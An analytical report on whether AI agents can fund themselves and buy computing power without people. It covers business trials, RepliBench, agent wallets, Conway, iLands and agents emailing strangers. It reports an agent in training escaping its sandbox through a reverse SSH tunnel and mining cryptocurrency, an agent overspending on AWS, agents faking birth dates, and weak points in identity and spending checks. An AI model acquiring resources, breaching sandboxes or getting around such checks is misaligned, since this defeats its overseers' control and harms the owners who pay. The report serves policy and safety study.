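The simulation is hard in other ways, and a real self-funding agent could easily fail as these agents did. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. Money from a sale takes nine days to clear, and the agent must then move it to the bank account that pays the bills. Two runs of GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their sales income had cleared. On 66 of the 177 days when an agent's account was overdrawn, the agent had enough money in its other account to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it. GPT-5.6 Sol paid more than 18 per cent of its purchasing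 budget to fraudulent suppliers, which it could afford only because demand was so high.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a simulation of this kind. Eight models, each in two set-ups, ran a shop for a simulated year, starting with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit. Demand came from the sales histories of 98,843 real products. All 16 combinations made money on average, and the best finished with about 59,500 yuan. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,600 yuan. A simple program that followed fixed rules averaged 24,500 yuan, and six of the combinations made less than that.

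*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulation of a year running a vending machine, shows a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of about $15,500, while Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. A self-funding agent doesn't need to match a person to survive in a simulation with guaranteed demand. In a real market, it would compete for customers with people who are better at the job and with scripts that cost almost nothing to run.

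CEO-Bench (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is closer to reality because the agent has to win its customers. It gave each of 16 models a simulated software company with $1 million, no customers and 500 days to run it. The agent buys advertising and has to work out from its sales records which channels work better on which groups of customers.

Only three of the 16 models finished their best run with more than the starting $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million, although GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Four models went bankrupt in all three of their runs. A program with fixed rules and no language model reached $15.8 million, more than any of the models. Chen and colleagues chose its rules by trying many versions in the simulator, which gave it an advantage over the agents. Even in this simulator, a formula sets the rate at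 which advertising money brings in customers, and no bot check stops the agent from placing an advertisement.

### Doing work and finding buyers

Tests in which agents are assigned tasks don't involve customers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, counts a freelance project as a success if the agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5 per cent at the time, and had risen to 41.3 per cent by November 2026, when Anthropic reported that result for Claude Fable 5.2. In the Andon Labs trial that began at the end of that month, the same model lost an average of $203 on each of its businesses.

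The rise greatly reduces the cost of failed work. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs an average of 40 attempts per job at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, but only about 2.4 at 41.3 per cent. The real saving is smaller, because an agent may fail at some kinds of project however often it tries, and a client may not wait for a third attempt. But work that once cost far too much to get right could now be profitable for an agent that somebody has already hired.

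The agent still has to get hired, and the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues has no separate term for the cost of this. If a click on an advertisement costs a and a fraction k of the people who click buy something, each sale costs a/k in advertising. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, so its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. If Fable had spent all of its $1,711 on advertising, each click would have cost $2.64 and each sale about $156, while the average sale brought in $63.

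At the typical human rate of 4 per cent, each sale would have cost about $66, and Fable would have been within a few dollars of covering its costs, not counting inference. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business. It also suggests that writing a better sales page could matter more to such an agent than doing better work, at least until customers come back or recommend it.

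A human freelancer with no reputation can join a marketplace, take low-paid jobs and build up reviews. Agents have trouble doing this because many platforms don't want them. Sami reports that dev.to, a site for programmers, banned it after about 30 days of regular posts, and that Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. Neither gave a reason. NEAR Agent Market, which is meant for agents, let it bid for jobs, but every bid failed. By day 40 it had lost all five channels it had tried. The bans may have been deserved, since a site that receives many automated posts has good reason to remove them.

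Sign-up forms cause a different problem, because they require facts that an agent does not have. In Andon Labs' trial, Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth. Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. The most honest agents therefore needed a person for these steps, but a self-funding agent would have no one to do them. An owner who wanted an agent to fund itself would have a reason to choose a less scrupulous model, or to train an open-weight model to be less scrupulous.

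Nothing in these trials suggests that agents cannot learn to find buyers, and people who start businesses often fail at it too. Bounties avoid this problem because someone has already decided to pay for the work, but agents must compete with others who can do it. The Manifund applicant's agent came first twice, but its earnings would not cover half a day of server costs.

### What three days cannot show

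A business that loses money in its first 77 hours may still be a good one. Rescheck Desk spent about $112 for each order and charged an average of $79. If each customer had ordered once more without seeing another advertisement, revenue would have been $158 per customer, enough for a profit before inference costs. Repeat orders are quite possible because a builder needs a new energy report for every house, whereas a family that has bought a funeral programme is much less likely to return. Three days is too short to show which businesses would get repeat orders, and the week after Thanksgiving is an unusual time to test them.

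The length of a run affects earnings even in simulation. When Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with. They conclude that the models are weak at short-term goals too, but part of the reason may be that advertising and development cost money immediately and take months to pay back.

The trials are also small. If 18 per cent of such businesses succeeded, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 15 failures in a row (0.82^15). Andon Labs' result therefore rules out most businesses started by these models quickly making a profit, but it is consistent with one in ten or one in 20 doing so. The range of plausible success rates is wider than this calculation suggests, because five businesses run by one model are likely to fail for the same reasons.

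Published trials may not be typical either, because people whose agents have found a profitable niche have reason to keep quiet about it, while an agent that invoices strangers makes a good story. But every trial here gave its agents something an agent on its own would lack, such as a bank account, free inference or a server someone else paid for.

A patient developer with savings might accept a low success rate to get one agent that can support itself. Suppose one business in 20 becomes profitable, and each failure costs $183, the average loss in Andon Labs' trial, plus $400 of inference. The 19 failures would cost about $11,000. An agent that starts with $1,000 and has to pay for its own inference would probably run out of money by the end of its second attempt.

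## Can an agent buy computing power without a person?

An agent with money still has to buy the computing power to run a model. As of late 2026, software can do nearly all the work of that purchase, so the main obstacles are providing a name for the account and money for the bill. The big cloud companies and the new services for agents require a person to supply both at least once. A few smaller companies accept cryptocurrency and don't ask for identity documents, so an agent with a funded wallet can buy from them without a person.

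| Step | The owner's existing cloud account | Cloudflare and Stripe's service | A host that takes cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The owner opened it earlier | The agent opens it for a person signed in to Stripe | The agent opens it, perhaps with only an email address and password |
| Identity | The owner's | The signed-in person's, which Stripe vouches for | No documents |
| Payment | The owner's card, often with no firm limit | The person's payment method, up to a monthly cap | A wallet that somebody has funded |
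| Server | The agent starts it | The agent starts it | The agent starts it |
| Running model | The agent buys model calls or installs an open-weight model | Usually model calls | Usually model calls |

In all three columns, a person does their part at the beginning. If its owner abandons it, an agent can keep renewing its server as long as the card works or the wallet has money. Requiring a person to get an agent started is therefore a much weaker safeguard than requiring one to keep it running.

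### An account in somebody else's name

In the service that Cloudflare and Stripe launched in April 2026, the agent chooses something such as a domain name from a catalogue and requests it with a single command. Stripe then confirms to Cloudflare who the signed-in user is. If that person's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the person has to approve the agent's access to it. If not, Cloudflare opens an account immediately and sends back the credentials.

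The new account belongs to the person, not the agent. Under Stripe's terms, the developer contracts directly with each provider, and Stripe is not the seller. A hosting company with a complaint about the agent can therefore contact the developer.

The customer's identity may not be well verified. Stripe vouches that somebody has signed in to an account, which is a weaker check than inspecting a passport. Cloudflare has designed the system so that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place. A company that makes a coding agent, for example, could open cloud accounts for its own users. If many platforms do this, the identity behind a new cloud account will be only as reliable as the sign-up process of the least careful platform that the provider accepts.

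The default cap of $100 a month applies to each provider separately. Stripe now lists more than 60 providers, so an agent that reached the cap with 60 of them would spend $6,000 a month. Since June 2026 Stripe has let developers set their own limit for each provider and see the combined spending in one place.

The catalogue is more useful to an agent that publishes websites than to one that runs a large model. Search Engine Journal notes that the launch partners, Cloudflare, Vercel and Netlify, all sell platforms for putting software online, and that none is a general-purpose cloud like Amazon's. The catalogue has since added databases and AI services, so an agent can probably find a model there, but it would pay for each call to the model rather than run its own copy.

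An agent can cover its costs under this arrangement without controlling its money. If it earned $500 a month, it could spend only $100 of that with one host until somebody raised the cap.

### Wallets and their limits

Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) argues that cards and bank accounts suit agents poorly, because agents have no government ID and often need to make payments too small to be worth a card fee. Lightning Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, since it develops software for the Lightning Network, which carries small, fast bitcoin payments. Its preferred protocol, L402, uses the same "Payment Required" code as x402 but settles in bitcoin.

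Larger companies have built or announced wallets for agents, but they all keep a person in charge of the budget.

| Wallet | What a person does | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's agentic wallets | Funds the wallet and monitors the agent | Programmable spending limits and controls on each session |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Sets a maximum for each agent's "Virtual Wallet" | That maximum |
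| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments | Funds the wallet and authorises the agent to use it | A spending limit for each session |
| Alby Hub | Starts the wallet and gives the agent a secret link to it | A monthly budget, if the owner sets one |

PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* describes Coinbase's controls, and *Agents that transact*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes Amazon's. A session limit does little if the agent can start another session, so AWS's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* advises developers to keep the power to create or enlarge sessions outside the program in which the model runs. It also has a person set up both the wallet and the session.

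In May 2026 Coinbase also released a tool that connects agents on various platforms to wallets on Base, its blockchain network, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). The agent uses a person's own Base account, so the agent's trades appear in that person's history.

These limits protect owners from their agents' mistakes, but they do not constrain an owner who wants the agent to spend freely, because anyone can create an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet and give the agent the keys without a company's approval. The products are good evidence of how cautious owners will run their agents, but they provide little evidence of what an agent with its own keys could do.

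What such an agent can buy depends on which companies accept its money. OpenRouter already takes cryptocurrency for model calls. Cloudflare expects small stablecoin payments to let agents try an API without opening an account, which would remove the first two steps of the purchase. BitLaunch's *Buy a high-speed, private OpenClaw VPS with Bitcoin* advertises servers by the hour for agents that run on OpenClaw. The company takes only cryptocurrency and requires only an email address and password. Conway, a service built for agents, also sells without an identity check.

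Amazon's wallet is different because it lets an agent pay other companies. The developer still needs an AWS account to run the agent there, and presumably still gets the bill for that.

### An agent that set up another agent

The best-documented example of a purchase without an identity check comes from Roland Bewick, a developer at the bitcoin wallet company Alby. In February 2026 Alby described how an agent running on OpenClaw rented a server, started a second agent on it and bought credits for the second agent to use a model. It paid for everything in bitcoin over the Lightning Network. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to an interview with Bewick, names the server company as LNVPS and the model service as PayPerQ, and says neither asked for identity documents.

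Bewick had already written the project's software and set up the first agent, which had a server and a way to pay for its model. Jake, a podcast host who interviewed Bewick, describes that agent as a personal assistant Bewick had built for tasks such as email and research. Bewick presumably supplied the bitcoin too, since nothing suggests the agent had earned it.

In Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw*, the normal set-up also begins with a person, who starts a wallet, copies a secret link from it and gives the link to the agent. In the guide's example, the agent asks the user to confirm the payment before it spends ten satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) on a podcast search.

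The second agent got its server, model credits and starting money from software, and no person had to enter a card number. If it could earn enough to do the same for a third agent, Bewick's initial work would be the only human contribution to the whole line of agents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can buy computing power without a person involved at the time of purchase, but it provides no evidence on whether the agent could afford to keep doing so.

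It also involved very little computing power, because the model ran elsewhere. Both agents could lose access to the model if PayPerQ, or a company that supplies it, stopped serving them. The account comes from Bewick and his employer, which promotes the idea that agents should pay in bitcoin.

According to the interview notes, agents need services like these because they cannot fill in CAPTCHAs, upload identity documents or wait for a verification email. This is too strong for late 2026, when an agent can wait for an email and bot checks stop only some agents. Identity documents are the more serious obstacle. Bewick gives another reason for keeping the agent separate: tying everything it does to its owner's name could cause the owner serious trouble. That would appeal to honest owners who value privacy and also to owners who expect complaints about what their agents do.

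### A $6,531 bill from Amazon

An agent with its owner's credentials does not need to buy computing power from a company that skips identity checks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts what happened when somebody told an agent to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026 the agent introduced itself on the project's website and asked the administrators to register it, because its instructions did not allow it to write the necessary code. It said it had a week to finish before the AWS key its user had given it expired.

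The agent decided the job needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and load balancers to share traffic between them. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run created another copy of the whole system. A day later AWS charged the owner's card $6,531.30, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People who followed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

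As far as AWS could tell, an existing customer was renting more servers. The key was valid and the card worked, so nothing prompted a new identity check. A stricter check when the owner opened the account probably wouldn't have helped, because the owner was a real person who had given the agent permission. Identity checks can help investigators find the person responsible, but they don't reveal that a customer has handed the account to an agent.

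DN42's volunteers noticed the agent at once because it told them it was an AI agent. They closed its request, later banned it, and adopted a rule that only real people could take part. The owner shut the agent down after about 24 hours and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

Cloud billing is too slow to catch this sort of mistake. AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a budget alert may arrive after the agent has spent the money. AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes, and InfoQ recommends that owners set alerts on the log instead. Owners can also give each agent a separate account that blocks large servers. They have good reason to take these steps, but the steps depend on the owner wanting to restrain the agent.

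A stolen access key works as well as one the owner has handed over. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its access keys from a server and used them to run up $14,000 of calls to Anthropic's Claude models in a day. The attackers were people, but an agent with such keys could use them the same way and get computing power without needing income, an identity or a wallet. It would lose that computing power when the victim cancelled the keys.

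The DN42 agent would have been very bad at funding itself, because it could buy servers easily but had very poor judgement about how many to buy. At the $17 a day that Andon Labs' businesses took in on average, it would have needed more than a year of income to pay the original bill. A mistake of that size would bankrupt an agent that relied on its own savings.

### Buying model calls or running a model

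Renting a server for an agent's files and tools is cheap. Running the model costs more, whether the agent buys inference from a model company or rents chips to run an open-weight model.

An agent that buys inference pays only for the calls it makes and can use the best models. If Anthropic or OpenAI cuts it off, it loses access to that company's closed models. An agent using an open-weight model hosted by several companies can switch hosts and keep the same model, though each host may also refuse to serve it.

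An agent that runs its own copy of a model avoids that risk and also escapes most safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off any monitoring and remove the model's trained refusals. But the agent would be somewhat less capable. In a 2026 evaluation, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

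The cost depends first on how much memory the model needs. A large open-weight model might have one trillion parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits, which makes the model smaller at some cost in accuracy. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the parameters take up:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB

A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all. The model fits on one such server, with 140 GB left over for the text it is processing. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up 1,000 GB and need two servers.

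Renting one server with 8 chips for 24 hours costs $192 for each dollar of a chip's hourly price. Segerie's $1 an hour is an illustrative figure from 2024, and prices vary with the host and contract length. The last column shows how many readers an advertising-funded site would need at $8.99 per thousand page views.

| Price per chip per hour | Server cost per day | Server cost per 30 days | Page views needed per day |
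|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $192 | $5,760 | 21,400 |
| $2 | $384 | $11,520 | 42,700 |
| $3 | $576 | $17,280 | 64,100 |

Even the lowest price is 11 times the average daily income of Andon Labs' businesses. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses together took in about $218 a day, enough to cover a server at $1 per chip, but they spent about $533 a day to earn that income. The article site in the earlier example broke even at 180 views a day when it bought its model calls. With its own server, it would need more than 100 times as many views.

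Stripe's default cap of $100 a month would pay for only 12.5 hours on this server at the lowest price.

The agent might save money by renting the large server for only a few hours a day. A small, cheap server could wait for orders and start the large one when there was enough work. But the large server must first load 500 GB of parameters, and downloading that much at one gigabit per second takes about 67 minutes. At $8 an hour for the eight chips, the agent would spend about $9 before the model produced any output. Storing the parameters close to the server would shorten the wait, for an extra fee.

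Sharing a server is probably a better way to save money. A model running on eight chips can answer several agents at once, so ten copies of an agent could split the cost and pay $19.20 a day each at the lowest price. That is close to what Andon Labs' businesses took in, though not to what they had left after paying for advertising. But shutting down the server would stop all ten copies.

For a single agent, buying inference from a model company is usually cheaper than running its own large model. At the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues give for MiniMax M2.5, nonstop use costs $24 a day, an eighth of the price of the cheapest server in the table. An agent that produced 50 tokens a second all day with GPT-5.2 would pay about $60 for its output, plus charges for the large amount of text that agents read. Running a large model makes financial sense only for a group of copies, or for an agent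 that expects model companies to refuse it.

A smaller model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 GB at 4 bits and fits easily on a single chip, which costs $24 a day at $1 an hour. Nonstop use of MiniMax M2.5 costs the same, and the smaller model would probably be much worse at earning money.

An agent that runs its own model still depends on a hardware host, and a customer who rents eight expensive chips is more conspicuous than one who rents a $5 server. Bewick's agent rented only the small kind of server. It is not yet known whether an agent could as easily rent a large AI server with bitcoin and no documents. This matters more than whether it can rent a small one, because an agent with only a small server still relies on somebody else's model.

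### What the UK's tests found

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is the most systematic test of these abilities. It covers 20 groups of tasks that an agent would need to master to obtain a model, get money and computing power, copy itself and stay running. The best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 groups, and in nine when AISI used the hardest version of each task.

These scores count a model as successful if any one of ten attempts works. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would therefore pass about half the time. This rule may be fair for starting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm. It is too generous for anything that a hosting company watches, because nine rejected applications could get the tenth blocked.

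The models did best at obtaining computing power. They could navigate a provider's website, choose a server of a sensible size and handle cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity check, even though AISI had built a simple one. Unwillingness may partly explain this failure, since AISI also saw models skip parts of tasks that seemed ethically doubtful. The *RepliBench* paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

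AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because better image generators came out soon after the tests. Its later report gives an average success rate for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 scored less than 5 per cent, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The average combines very different abilities, so it does not show how much the models improved at identity checks. The models were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and keeping copies running for a long time was still among their weakest areas.

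An agent that scores 60 per cent on separate tasks may be likely or unlikely to complete a whole purchase, depending on whether it can retry the tasks it fails. If it had to complete four tasks in a row, with a 60 per cent chance at each and no second attempts, it would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4). With up to three independent attempts at each task, its chance would rise to about 77 per cent. The most important obstacles are therefore those that do not allow retries. An agent is less likely to get a second attempt after a rejected identity document than after a mistyped server command.

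Those are still AISI's latest RepliBench figures, but they are more than a year old and probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 can do. Models have improved, and AISI has since found that agents score differently when evaluators let them use more computing. The tests also left out some real difficulties. AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could, and cautions that success in these simplified settings does not guarantee success on the real internet. Bot checks and login errors stopped Saul, the agent in Bottleneck Labs' app trial, long after models had learned to use a simulated cloud provider's website.

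AISI thought that an agent would struggle to use banks and other traditional financial services "without human enablers". This is a real barrier for an agent with no wallet that has escaped or lost its owner, but a much smaller one for an agent whose owner wants it to succeed, because the owner can pass the identity check in a few minutes and leave the rest to the agent.

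## Who would start such an agent

An owner can remove most of these obstacles, so the risk depends heavily on who would want to. A self-funding agent could arise in three ways: someone builds one on purpose, an owner abandons one that can keep paying its bills, or an agent starts acquiring money or computing power without being asked.

### Conway and Automaton

Sigil Wen, who announced the open-source agent Automaton in February 2026, thinks a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he argues that models already write code that experienced programmers use, but a person still has to sign in, hand over a key or approve a payment before a model can rent a server. Wen regards these steps as leftovers from a web designed for people. He argues that an AI that can think should be able to pay for the machine it runs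 on, because computing power is limited and costs money, and an AI that cannot pay has to stop.

In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) explains how Wen's project, Conway, puts this into practice. An Automaton wakes at set intervals, looks for work and checks its wallet. It spends less when its balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and inference in stablecoin from Conway Cloud, which doesn't require an account. It can also decide whether to install new versions of its code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Most of these parts already existed, but Conway combined them under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

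Two days after the announcement, Wen said that thousands of Automatons were checking GitHub for updates. That is a count of running programs, many of which may have the same owner, and it doesn't show how many can earn enough to cover their costs. Much of the money seems to have come from Wen, who was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, which agents used up within minutes. If 2,000 agents shared each $1,000, they got 50 cents apiece. Wen had also reached the limit on several personal credit cards.

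Wen said agents were looking for profit in prediction markets and online software, but would not say what worked, arguing that traders don't reveal their methods either. This is a reasonable excuse, but it means Automaton has no documented income. Wen expects most of the agents to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups.

An owner can stop an unprofitable Automaton by no longer topping up its wallet. A profitable one would keep running unless the owner could get access to its server or keys. Whoever runs Conway Cloud could presumably switch off every agent that rents computing power there, so even agents that no longer need an owner's money depend on one small project.

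Wen presents the work as a contribution to safety, arguing that people can watch an open project develop but can't see what happens inside a company. This is partly right, since anyone can read Automaton's code. But the code doesn't show what a particular agent is doing, and Wen says the profitable ones keep quiet. Anyone who copies the code can also delete the written laws meant to restrain the agent.

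Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objected that such agents "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", so people would be slower to notice and correct what an agent does. He wants Ethereum to provide limits on agents instead. Nader Dabit, a technology executive, defended the project as the sort of strange experiment that has often moved cryptocurrency forward. Christopher sympathises with both and would like to see more such experiments in controlled settings. Controlled settings would address much of Buterin's objection but give up the independence that Wen is trying to create.

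### iLands

The start-up PawLogic launched a more commercial version of the idea, iLands, in July 2026. Anyone can create an agent in its phone app. Each agent has a lasting memory and a balance of "tokens", the iLands unit of account for computing costs. It uses up tokens whenever it thinks, writes or uses a tool. It can earn more by working for people or other agents, and it can save them or give them away. An agent that runs out becomes dormant but keeps its memory and possessions, and somebody can revive it.

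Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, says in the company's *iLands launches* (2026) that most agents "finish a task and reset", and that the aim was to see what changes when their past stays with them. PawLogic also plans to use records of the agents' choices to train models and to predict how groups of agents would respond to a new price or rule. It can therefore benefit from agents that never make a profit, as long as their choices provide useful data.

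During a three-week trial, some agents formed a group that pooled tokens to rescue others close to going dormant. When PawLogic limited how much an agent could transfer in a day, the group began recording debts to settle later. Another agent spent most of its earnings on studying architecture, earned almost nothing from its drawings and went dormant. PawLogic, which is promoting a product, says it scripted none of this. The rescues may keep an agent active, but they only move tokens around, and somebody outside the group still has to pay for the computing.

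Smith (2026), a journalist who received several emails from iLands agents, posted a screenshot of figures given by Tang. More than 27,000 agents each spent an average of 230 tokens a day, and 1,000 tokens represented about $1 of computing. The average agent therefore cost about 23 cents a day, and all of them together cost about $6,200 a day.

Only 173 agents, less than 1 per cent, were dormant. This does not show that the agents can support themselves, because a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate. Smith posted the figures less than seven weeks after the launch, so many agents would still have been active even if they had earned nothing. Tang also said the company was covering much of the cost.

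At Tang's rate, a $20 job would keep the average agent running for 87 days. But one agent, Yun, told Tangermann that its service had received no orders in 26 days. In *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, users of the app complain that some agents cannot support themselves and ask for ways to take part that don't require "significant financial spending". This suggests that some users are paying to keep their agents running.

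PawLogic keeps far more control than Wen does. It runs the platform, sets the transfer limits and decides which tools the agents get. A client's payment stays with the agent, but the agent can spend it only while the company keeps the service running.

### Truth Terminal

An earlier AI bot, Truth Terminal, became rich in 2024 without having to find a customer. According to The Information, the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey released it on X that spring to post jokes and musings. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, according to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, an anonymous user created GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to the bot's wallet. The bot promoted GOAT, and the price soared.

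IQ.wiki valued the bot's holdings at more than $832,000 during the rise, and Index.vn gives a later figure of about $40 million. Both are values on paper, because selling a large amount of a joke currency would probably push its price down.

Truth Terminal's words attracted the money, but Ayrey stayed closely involved. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he filtered the bot's responses before posting them. He also managed its wallet and planned to move it to a trust or similar legal entity. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* describes the bot as semi-autonomous and often reliant on human judgement.

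A windfall can replace years of income. At the $10 a day that AgentForge's business agent cost, $50,000 would last more than 13 years and $832,000 more than 200. An agent with that much money and its own keys could keep running at a loss even after its owner died. Few agents are likely to get such a windfall, because both the gift and the GOAT boom depended on the bot being famous and unusual.

Some builders want agents that no person controls. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* argues that agents like Truth Terminal cannot prove they are autonomous while a person has to post their words or look after their passwords. Its experiment, TEE_HEE, keeps an agent's X password and Ethereum key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Outsiders can then check that the agent alone controls the account. The owner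 can no longer control the agent's money either, although whoever holds the hardware can still unplug it. The experiment supports Qu and colleagues' claim that some people will give up control of an agent without expecting a profit.

### Emails from agents

In August and September 2026, researchers, journalists and software developers reported emails from AI agents asking for work, money or conversation. Many of the emails came from iLands. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen pitches in three days, most offering research for about $25. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists other offers, including descriptions of surveillance footage and a story tip that agents were selling but almost nobody was buying.

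Emails to researchers also appear in Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, Kgomo, and *When the Senders Are Machines*. On his blog, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two that he had received.

| Recipient | Sender | What it wanted | Sign of a person's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness | iLands agents, about 40 emails in a week | Mostly donations or paid work | People create iLands agents |
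| Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher | An unnamed agent | Money to keep running | Unclear |
| Toby Ord | "Sam Ellis", a self-described agent and journalist | Information about agents that ask for funding | It wrote that a person reviews what it publishes |
| Cameron Berg, an AI researcher | "Isabella Cognita", running on Claude Opus 5 | A conversation about AI consciousness | Unclear |
| Bruce Schneier | "Tenner", a self-described Claude agent | An audience for its findings | Somebody gave it a server, money and rules |

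Tenner wrote that it had a server, a wallet containing $4.75, a limited budget for model calls and 24 hours to turn the $4.75 into $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks or claim to be human when someone sincerely asked. In Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Tenner reports that over 20 hours, CAPTCHAs, blocks on data-centre addresses and limits on new accounts always stopped it before an identity check could. Payment companies would also have taken two days to release any money. That delay was an obstacle mostly because of the deadline, since an agent with a month could have waited.

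One task market for agents accepted a wallet that Tenner had created 30 seconds earlier. The only task that would pay out in time required a $13.27 stake for a chance at $10.50. Tenner could not afford the stake, and it would have been a poor bet.

Nobody can tell from these emails how independent the senders were. A reader of Schneier's blog suspected that some senders were people pretending to be AI, and Schneier replied "Possibly", though both emails sounded like AI to him. Even if a model wrote every word, a person may have chosen the recipient and told the model what to ask for. Kgomo points out that an email's text does not reveal the sender's instructions or whether anyone approved the email. Sam Ellis mentioned a human reviewer, but a person who reviews what an agent publishes may not review whom it contacts.

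Tang apologised to Sebo, and iLands then added an unsubscribe link. Tang also said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but only the company has the records to check this, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Tangermann could not verify Tang's identity, although Tedium concluded that Tang appeared to be a real person.

Even if Tang is right, the emails are weak evidence that agents seek money unasked. PawLogic built a system in which every action uses up an agent's balance, gave the agents email and let them look for paying customers, so it didn't need to tell them to beg. One of Schneier's commenters described a similar result in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which an agent selling novelty mugs emailed about 200 people and organisations because it would be terminated unless it made a sale. In both cases, the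 agents found an annoying way to seek money, but people had created their need for it.

### Owners who walk away

An agent that charges its bills to its owner's card is unlikely to keep running for long if the owner neglects it. Christopher notes that an always-on agent can run up an unexpectedly large bill overnight, which gives the owner good reason to notice it. An abandoned agent with its own wallet can run for longer, but to run indefinitely it needs a very large fund or enough income to cover its bills. So someone must build a self-funding agent, or come close, before anyone can abandon one.

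Owners who receive the profit from their agents have the least reason to abandon them. If the money stays in the agent's own wallet, the owner gains nothing by checking on it and may lose interest. Any owner could also die or lose the keys to the agent. Agents could therefore end up under nobody's control even if no builder intended it, but there is no well-documented case of an abandoned agent covering its costs from its own income.

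### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The best evidence that an agent may seek resources without being asked comes from ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training to write software and carry out other long tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes how ROME practised in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside them. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that lead to success.

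Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to explore the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for coins. The team at first suspected a badly configured system or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs.

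The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and according to its logs, the model had started the steps that caused the traffic. It had diverted graphics chips from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer reach back in. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

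The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* overstates the evidence. The tunnel breached the sandbox, but the paper's account of the incident does not describe ROME copying itself to another machine. It also omits the amount of the coins and where they went. An agent trying to stay alive would need to keep the money somewhere it could reach later and spend it on computing power.

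The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, meaning that it emerged while the model was learning to do something else. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper does not explain how mining would have helped ROME with its tasks. Criminals often install mining software on cloud servers they have broken into, so ROME may have imitated a pattern in its training data. An agent with a lasting aim to survive should show it across separate episodes, for example by repeatedly saving coins and using them to keep running after its task had ended.

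The incident is still worrying. Most of the agents in the real-money trials failed because they couldn't find customers, but mining needs none, and it can be very profitable when somebody else owns the chips. The firewall detected the behaviour, but the team's measures of training progress had shown no sign of it. The researchers responded by tightening ROME's restrictions and training it on examples of safe behaviour.

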